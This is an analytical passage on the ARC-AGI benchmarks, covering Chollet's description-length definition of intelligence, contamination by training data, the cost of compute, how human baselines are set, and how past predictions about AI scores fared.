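Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills across a range of tasks, given the solver's prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. Anyone measuring it has to choose the range, or scope, first, because he doesn't think intelligence can be measured over every conceivable task. Skill is how well the solver's finished program handles new cases.

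He states the other terms using description length. Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough. K(S) is its length in bits, and K(S | x) is the number of bits still missing for someone who already has x. The priors, P, are the share of S that the solver has before any training:

P = [K(S) − K(S | solver at start)] / K(S)

Experience, E, adds up the relevant new information that the solver receives at each step of training:

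E = Σ [K(S | solver) − K(S | solver, new data)] / K(S)

A slow learner may have to see the same information many times before absorbing it, and it counts as new each time. Generalisation difficulty, GD, compares S with R, the shortest program that handles all the training cases perfectly:

GD = K(S | R, solver at start) / K(S)

If R also handles the new cases, GD is zero and the task required no generalisation. Each task then contributes

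value × skill × GD / (P + E)

to the solver's intelligence. The value is how much the tester cares about the task. Chollet averages over tasks and over the courses of training that lead the solver to succeed.

Suppose two solvers start with the same prior knowledge (P = 0.2) and reach the same skill on a task with generalization difficulty GD = 0.5. The first learns everything it needs in one pass, so its experience E is 0.8 and GD/(P + E) is 0.5. The second needs more repetition, so its E is 1.8 and the fraction is 0.25. By this measure the first is twice as intelligent, although both have the same accuracy.

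Accuracy measures only skill, which a developer can raise by adding priors or training data. Chollet gives the example of a lookup table that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a move, and copies the move from the one most like the current situation. With enough data, such a table could play any video game well while hardly generalising at all. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of its public release, weaker players found ways to beat it reliably.

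The same score can mean different things for people and machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must be good at learning, but a chess program may have got its skill from its programmers.

No one can calculate Chollet's formula, because no algorithm finds the shortest program in every case. ARC is instead designed to keep priors and experience roughly equal for all solvers, by requiring only core knowledge, giving a few demonstrations and testing on hidden puzzles. If those controls fail, a score is a much weaker measure of intelligence.

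With the invented lengths for b230c067, "least common" is both the intended rule and the shortest one that reproduces all three demonstrations. GD is then zero, so under this definition the puzzle adds nothing to a solver's intelligence, although many people get it wrong. Chollet reasons that a program ready for surprises must include information that past cases didn't require. This reasoning suits a changing world better than a puzzle whose designer chose the demonstrations to point to one rule. He lists the lack of any measurement of generalisation difficulty among ARC's weaknesses.

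He doesn't present the definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that.

### Were the puzzles new to the solver?

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, and he advised against tasks for which developers can generate new data at will. Developers generated ARC puzzles anyway. NVARC, the 2025 contest winner, relied heavily on computer-made puzzles, and Vahdati and colleagues say that the system with that year's top score of 24% used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. In Chollet's terms, these examples give a system much more experience, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence.

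Language models may have had similar practice without anyone planning it. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, its instructions didn't mention ARC or say which digit stood for which colour. The model still wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours ARC uses for those digits. *ARC Prize 2025* concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and calls the result "knowledge overfitting". Even if the hidden puzzles remain secret, they can be so similar to public ones that familiarity helps. The Foundation couldn't tell how much this familiarity had helped, or whether the developers had intended it.

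Practice familiarises a system with the kinds of objects and operations that puzzle designers use, but the system still has to work out which ones apply to a given puzzle. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so a system that only looked up old solutions would solve almost none of them. People also arrive with years of experience of shapes and patterns, but those in the CogARC study became no more accurate during up to two hours of puzzles. Networks therefore seem to gain something from massive practice that people either don't need or already have.

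The release of ARC-AGI-2 made it possible to test how well skill on the old puzzles carried over to new ones. The table shows the scores on the semi-private puzzles from May 2025 that Chollet and colleagues reported.

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ARChitects, 2024 contest winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Icecuber, 2020 contest winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |

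The Foundation treats scores below 5% as little more than noise. People's average accuracy was around 60% on both the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and the candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2, although the two studies tested different people under different conditions. The machines' skill was therefore much narrower than their first scores suggested. However, the designers wanted puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI, and deliberately made them resistant to program search. Some of the drop in the machines' scores came from that choice, and an ordinary new batch of puzzles would not have produced it.

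Some developers avoid the problem by limiting the training data. mvakde, whose small network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1, argues that the benchmark is still unsaturated as a test of data efficiency if language models and systems that use a lot of synthetic data are excluded. That score, from a network trained on about a thousand puzzles, may be better evidence of efficient learning than a much higher score from a model trained on much of the internet.

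### Should the cost of computing count?

Chollet's formula does not include the amount of computing used. In 2019 he thought that efficient use of information was more useful to study, and he mentioned computing, time, energy and risk only as possible additions. By 2025 the Foundation had made cost part of its reporting, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against the cost per puzzle. The Decoder quotes the Foundation as arguing that brute-force search could eventually solve ARC with unlimited resources, and that this "would not represent true intelligence".

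The argument is strongest for exhaustive search. With enough time, a program that tests every short rule will find the right one without learning from its failures. It can be as accurate as a solver that thinks of the rule on its third guess, but the amount of computation each uses will often distinguish them.

But a price in dollars is a poor measure of the number of guesses. Chollet and colleagues estimate that o3-preview cost about $200 per puzzle in its smaller run and $20,000 in its larger one, while Vahdati and colleagues use a figure of $4,500. From their figure, Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost of scoring around 90% on ARC-AGI-1 fell 390-fold in a year, to about $12 with GPT-5.2 Pro. They attribute most of the fall to running fewer attempts in parallel. Prices also depend on chips, electricity and profit margins, so they can fall without the program becoming more intelligent.

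The human cost is even less certain. When ARC-AGI-2 launched, eWeek reported a human cost of $17 per puzzle, which reflects what the Foundation paid people to take part. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize also calculated the cost of the energy a brain uses. At 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a 90-minute session costs 0.6 cents, or about 0.07 cents per game attempted. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about 27 times what the Foundation paid a person per game attempted, before bonuses, and about half a million times the cost of the brain's energy.

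Low cost doesn't show intelligence either. By the same calculation, running a brain for 2.3 minutes, the median time people spend on an ARC-AGI-2 test input, would cost about $0.00015 in electricity. AlexNot, the search program by Case and Danger, costs less than a quarter of that per puzzle but solves only 13% of the public puzzles. Cost is therefore most useful for comparing systems with similar accuracy.

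Contest limits offer a simpler control because every team gets the same hardware and time. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* described engineering as the main obstacle to high accuracy on the grid puzzles, but said that closing the efficiency gap would require new science. By December, four teams had passed 85% on the contest's limited hardware, and Frieder had reached a similar score on the public leaderboard with the help of model compression. Engineering evidently closed much of the efficiency gap too, although these results don't show that machines use as little energy as people.

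### Is it a test of vision?

*ARC-AGI is a Vision Problem!*, a 2025 paper by Keya Hu and colleagues, describes Vision ARC, a network that treats a puzzle as an image to transform, without producing a rule in words or code. Its success on some puzzles shows that a solver can get the right grid through something closer to perception than to explicit hypothesis testing. People may sometimes do something similar, as when the LessWrong author matched shapes at a glance.

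Other critics argue that language models failed because they couldn't read the grids properly. A model that receives a grid as rows of digits has to work out which digits line up vertically. This is harder with large grids, and ARC-AGI-2 has larger grids and more objects than its predecessor. Scores from 2025 could therefore understate how well the models reasoned. The ConceptARC results support this for images, since models often produced the intended rule but the wrong grid.

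Chollet also set out to test perception. His list of core knowledge includes the ability to divide a scene into objects, so a solver that can't do this lacks something the test assumes. But reading rows of digits isn't on the list, so a failure caused by the text format is weak evidence of a gap in core knowledge.

This objection matters less now that scores are high. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles must be able to read most of the grids. Perception also can't explain the biggest recent score differences on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6 Astra was shown the same games in both harnesses, but did far better in the one that preserved its private reasoning between moves.

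### Which people set the baseline?

The Foundation tested people on candidate puzzles for ARC-AGI-2 between November 2024 and May 2025. After a short tutorial, up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers in a conference room. Each received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test inputs, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Viewing a puzzle for more than five seconds counted as an attempt.

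The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved one or more of each puzzle's test inputs within two attempts, not that anyone solved every puzzle. A puzzle had to meet this standard to advance. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final evaluation sets.

A puzzle can easily meet this standard even if most people fail it. If each person has a probability p of solving it and n people try, the probability that at least two succeed is

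1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

With p = 0.3 and ten people, this is 85%. The rule also raises the recorded success rates of the puzzles that remain. If only two people tried a puzzle, it stays only if both solved it, so its recorded success rate is 100%. If four people try each puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it, the remaining puzzles will average a recorded rate of 64%, not 50%. The Foundation's figures for the final puzzles are probably somewhat too high for this reason, unless it calculated them from fresh attempts.

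A machine can appear to be behind people or ahead of them, depending on which human baseline is used. The table compares two machine scores with four human figures. Poetiq's harness scored 54% in late 2025, and Yi-Chia Chen's system won the 2026 contest with 91.25%.

| Human figure | What it counts | Poetiq, 54% | Chen, 91.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved | 46 points behind | 9 behind |
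| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged by puzzle | 21 behind | 16 ahead |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test inputs | 12 behind | 25 ahead |
| 60% | Average score of one test-taker | 6 behind | 31 ahead |

Vahdati and colleagues use 100% as human performance in their main comparison, although they also give the human average of 60%. The 100% figure combines the successes of a group of people, so the comparison is between one machine and a group. Pooling also raises machine scores. In 2020 the best single entry solved about a fifth of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, while all the entries together solved nearly half.

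The 100% figure is useful for checking whether the puzzles are fair, because a machine's failure on a puzzle would mean little if nobody could solve it. Comparing machines with people requires other figures, either an average for typical people or individual scores for the best ones. On ARC-AGI-1, two testers scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, while online workers averaged about 60% on the public evaluation set within two attempts.

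In online discussions in 2025, some AI researchers disputed that ARC-AGI-2 is easy for humans. They argued that the puzzles take real effort even for fairly smart people, and that ordinary online workers would probably score below 60%, since such workers had scored only about 60% on the easier ARC-AGI-1. They also suggested that AI systems were already about as good as a random person with limited time.

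The first part of the objection is convincing. People failed more than a third of their attempts, even with a tutorial and a bonus for every success. The Foundation reports that accuracy and speed varied considerably from person to person. The suggestion that AI had already caught up was much weaker in spring 2025, when o3 solved 3% of the puzzles. Online workers would have had to do far worse than the Foundation's participants to score that low.

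The Foundation found no clear relationship between people's scores and their occupation, programming experience or mathematical background. It takes this as a sign that the puzzles test general problem-solving rather than specialised knowledge. But the result shows only what the scores don't depend on. To show that the scores measure a general ability, researchers would need to find that they predict performance on other tasks. Psychologists call this validity, and Chollet acknowledged in 2019 that nobody had established it for ARC.

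### What the scores are taken to show

The ARC Prize Foundation says each version measures the "residual gap" between current AI and artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a rise from a low score to a high one means only that one particular gap has closed. The Foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove general intelligence, and it repeated this after Astra scored 99.9%. In December 2024 Chollet had suggested a different test, that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI.

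Critics can reasonably complain that this moves the goalposts, because Chollet's expectations were higher in 2019. He suggested then that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called the idea highly speculative and warned that unintelligent shortcuts might defeat the test. The Foundation's current position is more cautious, and it predates the latest scores.

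**Melanie Mitchell** distinguishes performance from competence. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, she compares puzzle solvers with chess players. Computers win largely by looking ahead through huge numbers of moves, while good human players search much less because they recognise the kind of position they face. She wrote that it would be disappointing if brute-force search solved ARC, and warned that a million-dollar prize would encourage methods that reach the target score without serving its purpose. Some models' correct answers were later found to rely on unintended rules, which is the sort of evidence her view predicts. Her view implies that researchers have to look at how a solver got a high score, since it may or may not have used shortcuts.

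People who think the scores show general reasoning can cite what the same models do elsewhere. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team connected the 2026 results with two mathematical advances, OpenAI's proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. The team said the work drew on the same abilities as the ARC-AGI-3 games: setting goals, planning, remembering and exploring. If models that do well on the games also solve famous open problems, it's hard to argue that they have learned only to play games.

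This is a step towards the validity that Chollet found missing, but it supports some scores much more than others. The 76-million-parameter network from the 2026 contest scored higher on ARC-AGI-2 than any general-purpose model had a year and a half earlier, but nobody would expect it to prove a theorem. A score is better evidence of general ability when the same system, without special training or a purpose-built harness, also does well on unrelated problems. However, software can check answers in both mathematics and grid puzzles, so success on both may not extend to problems without such reliable feedback.

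### Past predictions

In 2019 Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to tackle ARC. He expected a solver to search for programs in a language with core knowledge built in. This looked right for several years, because a program-search system won the 2020 ARC competition and language models did poorly.

When Knoop and Chollet launched the prize in June 2024, they wrote that "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed". In an interview that month, Chollet doubted that a language model would reach 80% within a year. Six months later, o3-preview scored 87.5%. Chollet had also said in the interview that how a model reached 80% would matter, because one trained on millions of similar puzzles could still be relying on memory.

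Chollet had not said that language models could never do it, and o3, unlike the models of early 2024, had learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had also trained it on public ARC puzzles. But o3 was still a language model, and nobody had given it a special language for core knowledge. Networks adapted by test-time training also won the 2024 contest, so deep learning succeeded in two forms within months of the forecast.

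The predictions about ARC-AGI-2 were similar. At its launch, ARC Prize (2025) said the benchmark would highlight gaps in ability that "scaling up" alone doesn't close. Chollet and colleagues wrote that steadily adding computing power would be "insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2", which would take new test-time methods or new kinds of AI system. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize in December.

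It's hard to say whether that prediction failed. The successful systems used both test-time methods, such as long reasoning and repeated refinement, and much more computing. Since nobody had specified what would count as a new idea, supporters and critics can both claim to have been right.

Claims about fundamental limits have held up less well. In their survey of the field as of February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues reported "fundamental limitations" in how AI systems of every type combined rules, and described interactive learning as unsolved. Before the end of the year, AI systems had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-2 and reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The survey correctly found that every type of system did worse on the newer puzzles, but a drop shared by all the systems of one period doesn't show that later systems will have the same weakness.

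### ARC-AGI-4

The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require solvers to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. In September the Foundation said it was also exploring how to test whether AI can improve itself.

In all the earlier versions, including ARC-AGI-3, the designers chose fixed rules and goals in advance. This makes scoring easy, because a grid either matches the answer or doesn't, and a player either completes a level or fails. But an answer key can't include ideas the designers didn't think of, so they will have to find a way to reward those ideas without also rewarding ones that only look new.
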